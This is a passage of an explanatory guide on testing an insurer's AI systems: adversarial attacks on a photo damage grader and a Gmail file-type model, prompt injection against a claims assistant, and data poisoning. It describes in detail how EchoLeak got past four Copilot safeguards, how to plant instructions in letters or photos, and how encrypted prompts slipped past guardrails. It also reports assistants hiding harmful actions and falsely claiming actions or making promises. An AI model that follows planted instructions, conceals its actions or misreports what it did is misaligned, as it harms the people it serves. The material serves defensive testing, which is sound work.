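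**Transfer attacks** run the gradient search on a substitute for the target model. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to imitate the probabilities that each target returned for network traffic records. They attacked the imitation for 50 steps, then sent the altered records to the real model. One target was a tree model, which they could not have attacked directly by gradient. The attack needs the target's probabilities, so it would have been harder against a system that returns only a label.

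### Why AutoAttack combines four attacks

A model that resists one attack can fail against another, so Croce and Hein's AutoAttack runs four and counts the model as failing on an input if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their step size automatically. The third looks for the smallest change to the input that changes the model's prediction, and the fourth is Square Attack with 5,000 queries per image.

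The two gradient versions use different losses because the usual loss can fail. When a model is almost certain of its answer, the gradient of that loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, leaving the search with no direction to follow. The alternative loss compares the scores of competing labels and is unaffected by their overall scale.

Two image classifiers from papers published in 2020 illustrate why one attack isn't enough. The figures give the percentage of test images that each model still classified correctly:

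| Test | Model by Pang and colleagues | Model by Xiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 93.5 | 79.3 |
| Gradient attack, usual loss | 89.5 | 40.0 |
| Gradient attack, alternative loss | 0.0 | 32.3 |
| Smallest-change attack | 0.0 | 79.3 |
| Square Attack | 35.8 | 20.4 |
| AutoAttack (any of the four) | 0.0 | 18.5 |
| Figure in the original paper | 31.4 | 52.4 |

A tester who ran only the first gradient attack on the model by Pang and colleagues would have called it very robust. The model by Xiao and colleagues had lower accuracy against all the attacks combined than against any single attack, because different attacks succeeded on different images. Croce and Hein tested 49 such models. For all but one, they found lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and in 13 cases the difference was more than ten percentage points.

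AutoAttack covers pixel limits only, so the insurer's tester still has to try crops and blurs separately.

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), an open-source Python library from IBM Research, automates attacks on models. The tester connects the model to ART, picks an attack and its limits, and receives the altered inputs. According to OWASP AI Exchange's review, ART handles images, text, audio, video and tables, and works with the main machine-learning frameworks as well as tree models. It also covers model theft, membership inference and some poisoning. The tester still has to supply the attacker's goal and the rules for a valid record. OWASP AI Exchange adds that tools of this kind contain published attacks, so passing them doesn't show whether a model can withstand new ones.

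### The test procedure

For the damage grader, a test could run as follows:

1. Choose the attacker's goal. Published figures usually count any wrong answer. A fraudster wants a higher grade, so the tester runs the attack once for each goal.
2. Fix the allowed changes and the effort. Here each colour value may move by at most 8, a gradient attack gets 100 steps per photo, and a query-only attack gets 1,000 queries.
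3. Measure clean accuracy, the share of unaltered photos that the model grades correctly.
4. Attack every photo that the model graded correctly, with several methods, and count it as lost if any method succeeds.
5. Check that the attack itself works.
6. Report robust accuracy together with the limits from step 2.

OWASP AI Exchange's procedure is instead meant to find one feasible input that would do unacceptable harm. The tester starts with the gradient attack, moves on to query-only and transfer attacks, then tries changes suggested by common sense. Once the tester finds such an input, the system has failed and the test stops. This is quicker than a full count and suits a system where one wrong answer is a disaster. The insurer can absorb some inflated estimates but needs to know how many to expect, so it should pay for the full count.

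OWASP AI Exchange also lets testers skip the gradient attack when no realistic attacker could obtain the parameters, but for the damage grader, skipping it would save only some computing time. The slower query-only attack can use the 200 photos in the test budget.

#### Checking the attack

A high score can come from a robust model or a weak attack. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists warning signs. An attack with no limit on the change should succeed on every input, because the attacker could replace the photo with a different one. More steps and a looser limit should raise the success rate. An attack that uses the model's parameters should beat one that doesn't. The model by Xiao and colleagues breaks this last rule, since Square Attack did better against it than either gradient attack. Such a result suggests that the defence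 has made the gradient useless without making the model much harder to fool.

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, 2021) describes six automatic indicators of a failed gradient search and a fix for each, so the tester does not have to diagnose every case by hand.

A control helps avoid the opposite mistake of crediting the attack with errors that any disturbance would have caused. Nassiri and colleagues tested random noise of the same size as their attack and subtracted the noise's success rate from the attack's. The attack succeeded more often than the noise in most settings, but not all. They also ran each unaltered record twice to check that the model gave the same answer. Both checks take a few minutes on the damage grader.

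### The insurer's results

Suppose the tester uses 1,000 photos. The grader gets 940 right before the attack and 610 after it. Robust accuracy, which public leaderboards use to rank models, is 610 out of 1,000, or 61%. The attack turned 330 correct grades into wrong ones, so its success rate is 330 out of 940, or 35%.

The two percentages don't add up to 100 because they have different denominators. The 60 photos that the grader got wrong from the start lower its robust accuracy, but they don't count as successful attacks. With 1,000 photos, chance alone could move the robust accuracy by about three points either way, so a retest result of 63% would not be evidence of an improvement.

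Many of the 330 errors would cost the insurer nothing. If the attack makes the model grade a severe dent as "light", the claimant gets less money. Suppose 210 of the errors raise the grade and 120 lower it. Of the 940 photos, 140 already have the top grade, which leaves 800 that a fraudster could exploit. The success rate for errors that raise a payout is then 210 out of 800, or 26%.

That figure is too low, for the same reason that Zeng and colleagues found only 3.7 successes on the loan data. The attack was looking for any wrong grade, and it stopped as soon as it found one, even if the grade was lower. The tester has to run it again with a higher grade as the goal. Suppose it now succeeds on 290 photos:

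| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 940 / 1,000 | 94% |
| Robust accuracy, any wrong grade | 610 / 1,000 | 61% |
| Attack success rate, any wrong grade | 330 / 940 | 35% |
| Payout-raising errors, sorted out afterwards | 210 / 800 | 26% |
| Payout-raising errors, attack aims for them | 290 / 800 | 36% |

The report to the insurer should start with the last row. The tester then uploads the 290 photos through the customer app and states how many still get the higher grade.

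Some errors also cost the insurer more than others. Kireev and colleagues define the attacker's profit as the gain from a successful attack minus its cost, and assume that an attacker goes ahead only if the profit is high enough. They also found that a defence which treats all errors as equally bad can leave a model less robust against attackers who pick the profitable ones. If 250 of the 290 photos raise the estimate by €600 each and the other 40 by €3,000 each, those 40 account for €120,000 of a possible €270,000. So if the insurer can fix only one weakness, it should start with the photos whose rating jumps from "light" to "severe".

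### The Gmail study

In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) tested Magika, a model in daily use in Gmail, with Google's permission. Gmail first runs a quick scan of attachments for known malware signatures. Magika then helps identify each file's type, and Gmail sends the file to a specialised scanner for that type. If Magika misidentifies a PDF, the file may never reach the PDF scanner.

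Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, 512 each from the start, middle and end. Google had published the model with the same parameters it used in production, so the researchers could run a gradient attack on their own copy and expect it to work on Gmail.

The first attack on Magika did not require the altered files to still open. In a test on 1,130 files of 113 types, changing five bytes was enough to fool Magika in 90% of cases. The second attack changed only bytes that can be altered without breaking the file, such as comments in a PDF or file names inside a ZIP archive. Across seven common formats, changing 13 bytes fooled Magika in 90% of cases, and with more bytes the attack always succeeded. Office documents needed the most changes.

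These rates measure how often Magika named the wrong file type. The researchers present only one proof of concept for the whole Gmail pipeline, a malicious PDF. They chose one that popular virus scanners did not detect, altered it to get past older file-type checks as well, and removed the ".pdf" ending because Gmail appeared to send files with that ending straight to the PDF scanner. Gmail delivered the message to a second account they controlled, and the file opened normally on a computer running Ubuntu. The paper's abstract combines the two results, so a reader could easily conclude that 90% of malware files got through Gmail, but the researchers did not measure that rate.

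#### How well the attack transferred

The researchers next tested whether the attack would still work if Google kept the production model secret. An attacker would then have to train a substitute on similar data. They used one substitute that differed from the target only in its random starting point and the order of its training data. Changing ten bytes succeeded 35% of the time, compared with about 90% when the attacker had the real parameters. But an attacker can train several substitutes and search for a change that works against all of them. As the number of substitutes grew, the success rate approached that of an attack on the target itself.

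Other ways of making the secret model differ from the attacker's substitutes had the same weakness. When the researchers changed which parts of the file the secret model reads, attacks built on a single substitute transferred poorly, but attacks built on large collections of substitutes, up to 4,096, succeeded more than 90% of the time. Each of these defences raised the attacker's computing costs, but a well-funded attacker could afford them.

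#### What the new defence achieved

Google adopted a defence that scrambles a file's bytes before the model reads them. It uses one round of the encryption standard AES with a secret key, and Google trains the model on scrambled files. A change that fools a model trained with one key has a different effect under another key. More rounds scramble the bytes more thoroughly but sharply reduce the model's accuracy. One round adds less than a microsecond per file.

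The researchers tested the method against an attacker who knows how it works but doesn't have the key, and who trains 512 substitute models with their own keys. This attacker had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Some of those successes may be ordinary model errors, since changing many bytes at random also causes errors.

Part of the gain suggested by the abstract's figures, "50 bytes for 20%" and "13 bytes for 90%", comes from secrecy alone, because the attacker lacked the parameters in the first case and had them in the second. The attacks with many substitutes are the fairer comparison, and the new defence still does much better than the others against them. It does not stop somebody who steals the key and the parameters, or who can make a very large number of queries. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the number of bytes is a poor measure of an attacker's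 effort because malware works just as well after a thousand changes as after ten.

The insurer is in a similar position if its builder started from a public image model, because a fraudster could download the same model and use it to train substitutes. The tester should ask which public model the builder used and include it in the transfer attack.

### Defences and their costs

**Adversarial training** means attacking the model while it learns and adding the altered inputs, with their correct labels, to the training data. Zeng and colleagues found it the strongest defence for their neural network on the three datasets with realistic constraints. It raised the loan model's score under attack from 0.105 to 0.316, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how well a model ranks the rare bad cases above the rest. But the team trained and tested with the same kind of attack at the same strength, which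 favours the defence. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) reports large gains mainly when the test attack matched the training attack.

Training a model against attacks can lower its accuracy on ordinary data. The credit-scoring paper found no material loss for its larger models. In the Gmail study, training against ten-byte changes lowered Magika's accuracy on unaltered files from 99% to 97%, and training against 15-byte changes took it below 90%. Attacks larger than those used in training still succeeded almost every time. If the damage grader's accuracy fell by two percentage points, two more honest customers in every hundred would get a wrong grade. Training also takes longer, because each round includes an attack.

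**Input checks** reject or clean up suspicious inputs before the model sees them. They are easy to add, but simple ones may do nothing. When Zeng and colleagues clipped extreme values in each field, the loan model's score under attack stayed at 0.105. On simulated card payments, clipping lowered the score from 0.501 to 0.326. A check aimed at a known trick can do better. The insurer could require one photo to show the whole car and its number plate, which makes it harder to hide undamaged parts by cropping, though some honest customers will have to retake their photos. The tester must run an adaptive attack on any such check, searching for inputs that get past both the check and the model, since a fraudster whose photo is rejected will try to find out why.

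**Query limits** slow the search. Hiding the provisional grade does too, though customers like to see it. The insurer should count photos by policy and bank account as well as by login, because opening another login is easy. Neither limiting queries nor hiding the grade affects a transfer attack, which may need only one upload.

**Human review** helps most against computed pixel changes, which the model handles worst but which do not mislead an assessor. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) notes that manual checks by human operators could deflect attacks. A cropped photo is harder for assessors because they can't see the missing half of the car either, but they can ask for another picture.

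Zeng and colleagues observe that reviewing every card transaction is too expensive, and the same is true of photo claims. At 300 claims a day and five minutes each, the insurer would need 25 hours of assessors' time a day. If one claim in ten has an estimate above €2,000, reviewing only those takes two and a half hours. A fraudster who learns of the threshold will stay just below it, so the insurer should also review a random 5% of the smaller claims, which adds a little over an hour a day.

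## How is a language-model application tested against prompt injection?

A tester hides instructions in text that the application reads, such as an email or a PDF, and checks whether the application carries them out. The tester has to cover every way an attacker's text could reach the model, and repeat each attack many times, because the same email can fail nine times and work on the tenth.

### Why no escaping rule separates instructions from data

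NIST's taxonomy compares prompt injection to SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C considers the comparison dangerous because it suggests that the same fix will work for both.

A program can prevent injection attacks on a database by sending commands and values separately, in a parameterised query. An older method, escaping, marks the few characters that have a special meaning so that the database reads them as ordinary text.

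A language model has no separate input for data. It receives the system prompt and a claimant's letter as one sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and predicts the next token from all of it. A developer can put tags around the letter and tell the model to treat everything inside them as data. This makes the model less likely to follow instructions in the letter but doesn't rule it out, because the tags and the warning are just more text in the same sequence. Escaping special characters doesn't help, because an instruction doesn't need any. For example, "Please pay the balance to the account below" is an ordinary line on a garage's invoice, but a model that can make payments could follow it as an instruction.

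David C suggests treating the model as a confused deputy, a program that someone can trick into using privileges they don't have themselves. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that language models are "inherently confusable", so developers can make attacks less likely and less damaging but should expect some risk to remain. If a client cannot accept that risk, the task may be unsuitable for a language model. His argument is about how current models work, and he doesn't claim to prove that the problem can never be fixed.

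### EchoLeak

In January 2025 the research group Aim Labs told Microsoft about a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their email, files and chats. An attacker only had to send an employee an email containing instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved that email, the instructions made Copilot put confidential information into the web address of an image. The employee's browser automatically tried to load the image, which sent the information to the attacker's server without the employee clicking on anything.

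Four safeguards failed, according to Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*:

- A classifier looked for prompt injection in incoming text. It missed the email because the instructions seemed to address the human recipient and never mentioned an AI.
- A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it did not recognise a less common way of writing them.
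- A browser rule allowed images only from approved addresses. One approved Microsoft service would fetch other addresses on request, so the attacker could go through it.
- Copilot normally named the sources of its answers. The email asked its reader not to refer to it, and Copilot complied.

The researchers also had to get Copilot to retrieve the email. They made it long, with sections on many ordinary office topics, so that it would match many different questions.

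Microsoft registered the EchoLeak flaw as CVE-2025-32711 and rated it critical, at 9.3 out of 10, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, date the fix to May 2025, a month before the flaw became public, and report no evidence that criminals had used it. They still call it a "real-world" exploit, which is accurate only in the sense that the affected product was real. Ravia presents EchoLeak as the first of its kind. Willison (2025), in a short comment on the disclosure, *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes it as an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. The earlier variant he describes needed the user to click a link.

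### Listing the text sources and the actions

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) recommends starting with the harm an attacker could cause and working backwards to the possible attacks. The paper draws on the work of Microsoft's AI red team, which had tested more than 100 products by October 2024.

For the insurer, the tester can draw up a grid. The rows are the sources of text that the assistant reads: emails, attachments, stored letters, free-text fields in the claims database, questions from staff, and replies from the assistant's own tools. The columns are the actions the assistant can take: issuing a payment, sending an email, changing a claim record, searching the document store, and displaying an answer. Displaying an answer can leak data, as it did in EchoLeak.

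Six sources and five actions make 30 pairs. For each one, the tester writes down a harmful end state and the record that would prove it. Some examples:

| Text source | Action | Harmful end state | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email from outside | Issue a payment | Money goes to an account that the claim doesn't list | Dummy payment ledger |
| PDF attachment | Send an email | A message contains another claimant's reference number | Test mail server |
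| Stored letter | Display an answer | The handler's browser sends claim data to an outside address | Log of the tester's server |
| Free-text field | Change a record | The bank account on a claim changes | Database before and after |
| Staff question | Display an answer | The assistant writes a fake garage invoice | The answer itself |

David C suggests finding the worst end state for a tool by asking what the attacker could do with direct access to it. A thief with direct access to the payment tool would probably issue many payments of just under €500, so the tester should count repeated payments as well as single ones.

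The grid should include photos as a source of text. In one of Microsoft's tests, a model that usually refused harmful requests typed as text often complied when the testers placed the same instructions on a picture. A claimant could put a printed note with instructions for the model on the dashboard before photographing the car.

The test budget allows seven days for payments and four for disclosure, so the tester can cover those threats well and sample the rest of the 30 pairs. The report should list the untested pairs, because readers will otherwise assume that they passed.

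### Running the attacks

The test instructions should reach the system by the same route as an attacker's. The tester sends a real email to the test copy's inbox, where it passes through the spam filter, the PDF converter and the guardrails. Pasting the text into the prompt would skip these steps and could make the system look weaker or stronger than it is.

To test a stored letter, the tester sends it in and measures how often ordinary questions from staff retrieve it, and how often the assistant follows its instructions once it is retrieved. If the first rate is 40% and the second is 5%, the attack works for 2% of questions. With both rates, the insurer can tell whether a low success rate is due to the model or just to the search engine. OWASP AI Exchange also recommends planting instructions in documents that rank low in the search results, since a later sorting step may move them up.

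The tester then varies the attacks with synonyms, other languages, different formatting and encoded text. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that smaller models often can't read encodings such as base64, so testing them with base64 would probably waste time. A larger model may read it easily, which is one more reason to screen the attacks again when the model changes.

Each attack also needs a control, which is the same letter without the planted instruction. If the assistant also pays the wrong account in the control runs, it has an ordinary fault that doesn't depend on the injection.

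### Scoring actions instead of replies

An agent can do something harmful and still give a normal answer, so a tester who reads only its replies can miss a successful attack. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, held a three-week public contest in which an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out a harmful action and hid it from the user. The 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3%. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), the paper on the contest, notes that users tend to see only the final response.

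The opposite mistake is also possible, because a model may claim to have done something it hasn't. The consulting firm Milliman built a travel assistant for holidays in Cornwall and had the security company DeepKeep attack it. Milliman's *Securing AI agents* (2026) lists nine findings. The assistant revealed the database query behind an answer, made so many tool calls that an outside service stopped responding, gave out a supposed third party's booking details, and said it had added a column to the hotel database. It also promised a free night after the tester planted a fake system instruction and pleaded hardship.

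DeepKeep tested the assistant only through its public interface, with no access to the code. For several findings, the evidence Milliman cites is what the assistant wrote. The assistant could have invented the third party's booking details, and the free night may never have reached a booking system. With access to the database, DeepKeep could have settled both questions in minutes.

A chatbot's false promise can cost a company money, as in the 2024 case Milliman mentions, in which a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to honour a fare that its chatbot had made up. If the insurer's assistant writes to claimants, a promise to pay belongs among the harmful end states that testers check for, and the outgoing email would show that it happened.

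The tester should count the assistant's attempts to pay separately from the payments that went through. If the assistant tried to pay 40 times in 300 runs and the payment software refused each time, the insurer lost nothing, but its protection against these payments depends entirely on that software.

### Scanners and human testers

Garak, an open-source scanner from NVIDIA, comes with a library of attack prompts. It sends them to a model, runs a detector on each reply and reports how many attacks succeeded. PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source framework, leaves more decisions to the tester, who chooses the target, the goal, the ways of rewriting each prompt and the scoring method. PyRIT can also use a second language model to write follow-up messages when the target refuses.

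Garak is convenient for a nightly check, and PyRIT for attacks designed around one application. To use either for the insurer, someone has to write a connection that delivers each attack as an email and reads the result from the payment ledger, because neither tool has a built-in way to identify which accounts a claim lists. Without this connection, a clean scan shows only that the model resisted a set of published prompts, few of which are likely to mention insurance claims.

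Human testers are better than automated tools at combining weaknesses. In one Microsoft operation, the team used prompts in a less common language to discover the names of an application's internal functions. They then planted instructions that made the application write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract private data. The team wrote the prompts by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that simple methods like these often work as well as gradient-based attacks, and sometimes better. They also credit PyRIT with finding serious flaws faster, but they don't give success rates for either approach, so a client can't use the paper to decide how to divide a budget between tools and people.

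DeepKeep divided the work in a similar way. An automated agent ran attacks in bulk, and researchers handled the longer conversations.

Testers also differ greatly in skill. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of test results, reports that 4,508 contest participants attacked 26 models and only 1,179 participants ever succeeded. They were members of the public rather than hired professionals, but one person's failure to break the assistant is still weak evidence that it is secure. The insurer would learn more from two testers working three days each than from one working six.

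### How an automated judge can misgrade

Some end states leave no clear record. For example, an answer might reveal the contents of another claimant's letter in different words. Detecting this requires reading the answer, and testers often use a second language model, called a judge, to do it.

A judge model can count a refusal as compliance if the refusal repeats the request, or treat a promise to act as the action itself. It may also follow the attack, since the text it grades can contain the planted instructions. When successful attacks are rare, even a small share of false alarms distorts the result. Suppose the assistant leaks data in 30 of 3,000 runs, a rate of 1%. A judge that detects 80% of leaks finds 24 of them. If it also raises a false alarm in 2% of the other 2,970 runs, it adds about 59, and the reported rate is 2.8%.

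*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a study of two Anthropic models, removed false alarms by having every apparent success judged again. This does not catch successes that the first judge missed. For the insurer, a person should read every run that the judge marks as a success, plus a random sample of those it marks as failures. A text search for the invented claimants' reference numbers can also find many leaks without a judge.

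### What 300 clean runs establish

Suppose the tester sends the same email to the assistant 300 times and no payment goes out. If each run has the same chance p of success, independent of the others, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 300 times. The upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

> (1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p ≈ 1%

If 300 injection attempts in a row fail, the 95% upper bound on the attack's success rate is 1%. This means that if the true rate were above 1%, the tester would see 300 straight failures less than one time in twenty. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick estimate of this bound when all of them fail.

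The bound applies to a single attempt, but an attacker can make many. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 200 independent attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^200).

| Clean runs | Upper bound per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 200 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | About 1% | 87% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | 18% |

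At five model calls per attempt, the test in the last row takes 15,000 calls for one wording, or just over four hours at one call a second. The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but the test can't show that.

If some attacks succeed, the tester can estimate the success rate only within a range. Three successes in 300 runs suggest a rate of 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2% to 2.9%. Suppose the builder then changes the system prompt, and no attack succeeds in 300 new runs. The change may have helped, but both results would also be unsurprising if the rate were 0.5% before and after it. To measure an improvement this small, the tester needs several thousand runs before the change and several thousand after.

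### Where independence fails

Chance affects whether an attack succeeds, even when its text stays the same. Pangea, a security company, collected nearly 330,000 attempts in a public challenge in 2025 and found that a failed attempt could later succeed with identical content, according to BetaNews' *GenAI vulnerable to prompt injection attacks* (2025). But real attempts are not independent trials with the same probability of success.

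One reason is that some wordings work more often than others. If one of 100 wordings always works and the other 99 never do, the average success rate is 1%. An attacker who picks one wording at random and sends it 200 times has only a 1% chance of success, while an attacker who tries each wording in turn is certain to succeed by the hundredth email. The table's 87% is wrong for both attackers. The insurer's report should therefore give a success rate for each wording, starting with the one that succeeds most often.

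Figures for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February 2026, show the same effect. When the model controlled a computer through its screen, without extra safeguards, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and 78.6% within 200, according to VentureBeat. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, 99% of attacks would have succeeded by the 24th attempt, so some attacks or situations must have been much harder than others.

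Attackers who learn from each reply can succeed more often than they would with the same number of independent tries. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports Cisco's tests of 15 commercial models, which used single prompts and conversations averaging just under five prompts. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the success rate was 2.7% for single prompts and 24.7% for conversations. Five independent tries at 2.7% would give only about 13%, so the conversations seem to have helped beyond allowing more tries. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rate rose from 3.6% to 16.2%. Five independent tries would give about 17%, so repetition alone could explain that increase. These comparisons are rough because the two tests used different prompts.

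However, Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that all three of Amazon's Nova models resisted multi-turn attacks better than single prompts. The insurer needs multi-turn tests mainly for the staff chat window, where a dishonest handler can reframe a refused request or split it into harmless-looking parts. A claimant who writes to the inbox gets less feedback, although receiving a payment would clearly show that an attack had worked.

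Attempts can also succeed or fail together. For example, if the vendor updates the model, every later attempt faces a different system. Detection also helps the insurer by stopping later attempts. David C recommends logging failed tool calls, because attackers usually have to refine their attacks. If staff block a sender after an alert on the third refused payment, that sender cannot go on to make 200 attempts.

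### Developers' figures by number of attempts

AI developers publish test results for new models in documents called system cards. Some of these now give success rates for repeated attempts:

| Model and test | First attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, controlling a screen | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 0% | 0% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
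| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |

The first two rows show the same model in different environments. A client who reads only that Opus 4.6 withstood every attack would overestimate the security of an assistant that works through a screen.

The Gray Swan benchmark consists of 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 20.0% within 15 attempts in a comparison on this benchmark. Anthropic published the comparison in July 2026 and, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed, helped develop the benchmark, so a buyer has some reason to look for outside results.

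By September 2026, Anthropic was describing Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on this benchmark. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results that Gray Swan published in December. An attack succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon, and 94.3% against NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which anyone can download. Gray Swan had moved to version 2.0 of the benchmark by then, so these figures may not be comparable with those from July.

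A client should also check how many scenarios a perfect score is based on. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios with two additional safeguards switched on. Without them, the attack success rate was 3.7%. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of those the model will face, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeds would still be 2.3%.

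Other tests give much worse results. In *ENT-IPI Bench*, Cohen and Segal (2026) tested eight leading models as company agents in 147 hostile scenarios, and every model failed in most of them. Their employer, Alice, sells AI security, so it has the opposite interest from the developers. The insurer can use published figures to choose between models, but it can only measure how often attacks on its assistant succeed by testing with its own prompts, tools and letters.

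### Defences and what they cost in usefulness

**Model training.** Developers train models to give the system prompt priority over instructions in documents. The insurer can't train its rented model, but it can choose a more resistant one. The difference between 2% and 94% within 15 attacks is large enough to base that choice on. Stronger resistance may make the assistant less helpful, because a model that ignores every request in a claimant's letter will also ignore legitimate ones, such as a change of address.

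**Guardrails.** A classifier can check each letter before the model reads it. DeepKeep's product caught 94% of attacks on Milliman's travel assistant and blocked 4% of legitimate requests. Milliman doesn't give the number of attacks, and DeepKeep supplied both the product and the attack exercise, so other companies can't count on the same result. At these rates, an insurer that receives 500 letters a day would have to check about 20 harmless ones by hand. If an attacker sent 50 different emails, each with an independent 6% chance of getting past the classifier, there would be a 95% chance that at least one got through, though it would still have to mislead the model.

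A guardrail's position matters as much as its accuracy. Milliman tested the product only on users' messages. In another of its tests, a hotel owner added a false notice to the hotel's database entry, claiming that rival hotels had lost their licences, and the assistant repeated the claim to a customer who had asked an innocent question. A check on the customer's message could not have found the attack, because the false notice was in the database.

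Classifiers also have trouble with text that looks harmless when they read it. The EchoLeak email read like a note to a colleague. According to SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts*, a researcher at the security company Adversa hid encrypted instructions in a web page in August 2026, and xAI's Grok decrypted and followed them after the check. David C warns especially against lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly.

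The tester should directly measure how often attacks get past both the model and the guardrail. A seller may instead multiply their separate failure rates. If the model follows 0.2% of attacks and the guardrail misses 6%, the product is 0.012%, or about one in 8,000. This is correct only if the two defences fail independently, and an instruction that reads like normal claims business may well get past both.

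David C recommends limiting what the assistant can do, using a rule that came out of an online discussion between two developers. When a model reads text from somebody, its privileges drop to that person's. A claimant can ask for money but can't issue a payment, so an assistant that has just read a claimant's letter couldn't issue one either. The rule protects the insurer even when the injection works, but it also removes most of the benefit of automatic payments, because nearly every payment begins with a letter.

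The insurer could keep part of that benefit by splitting the work. A model with no tools would read the letter and fill in fixed fields for the claim number, invoice number and amount. The payment software would then apply its usual limits on amount, account and claim status. A planted instruction could still inflate the amount, much as a dishonest invoice could, but it couldn't redirect the money. Letters that don't fit the fields, including some from honest people with unusual claims, would go to a claims handler.

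To prevent leaks, the insurer can break up a combination that Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft's fixes reportedly included options to keep outside emails out of some of Copilot's answers, though Copilot may then miss relevant information. The insurer needs outside emails because claims arrive that way. It can block images and outside links in the chat window, but handlers would then have to open a garage's website themselves. It can also restrict each search to the claim the handler has open, though this makes it harder to compare a suspicious invoice with others from the same garage.

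A claims handler could approve every payment, but at 100 payments a day and two minutes each, that would take three hours and 20 minutes a day. Staff who approve nearly everything soon stop reading carefully. OWASP AI Exchange advises testing whether urgent wording or a flood of requests gets a bad payment approved. Requiring approval only for the first payment to a new account would take less time and still cover the payments a thief needs most.

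The tester can use the control letters from the attack test to measure how much each of these defences disrupts ordinary work. The tester runs 200 ordinary letters with each defence on and off, and counts how many the assistant handles correctly. If a guardrail cuts the attack success rate from 1% to 0.5% but sends 30 more of those letters to a handler, the insurer may prefer to spend the money on the payment software.

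## How is the risk of data poisoning assessed?

An assessor finds out who could have tampered with the data a model learns from or retrieves, looks for signs of tampering in the data and the finished model, and measures what a successful attack would achieve. No check can prove that a model has no backdoor, so the assessor also tests how quickly the client could undo the damage.

### The five entry points

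The insurer's claims assistant currently runs on a rented language model. Suppose the insurer plans to replace it with a model it can download, and to fine-tune that model, which means training it further, on 50,000 letters from past claims and the replies that staff sent. An attacker could then tamper with the assistant at five points:

| Entry point | Who could write to it | Can the insurer or the consulting firm inspect it? |
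|---|---|---|
| Pre-training data, the mass of web text from which a language model first learns | Anyone whose web pages the developer collects | Usually neither, unless the developer publishes the data |
| Downloaded model | The developer, anyone who altered and re-uploaded the model, anyone who broke into the account that hosts it | Both can examine the parameters, but nobody can simply read a backdoor in them |
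| Fine-tuning data | Claimants and garages who wrote the letters, staff who replied, contractors who prepared the files | Both, in full, if the contract gives the firm access |
| User feedback | Anyone whose ratings or corrections go into training | Both for the insurer's own records, neither for the developer's |
| Document store | Anyone who can email the claims inbox, staff, any program that adds files | Both, in full |

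The damage grader has four of these entry points. Its builder may have started from a public image model, and the grader uses past claim photos as fine-tuning data and assessors' corrections as feedback.

Feedback is an easily overlooked way to poison a model. Developers often train a language model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. A dishonest claims handler could prefer the harmful answer whenever the question contains a trigger and rate everything else honestly. The insurer should therefore ask whether anybody trains a model on the ratings from the staff chat window, since the attack only works if somebody does.

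OWASP's *Development-time threats* recommends protecting a document store with the same controls as training data, because both determine how the model behaves.

### How a model learns a backdoor

Training adjusts a model's parameters so that the outputs in the training examples become more likely. Suppose 250 of the 50,000 letters contain the same unusual phrase, and the reply to each one approves an invoice without asking for photos. No honest letter contains the phrase, so no example contradicts the link between the phrase and the approval. The model still learns to handle ordinary claims properly from the other 49,750 letters. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the result as a learned conditional instruction.

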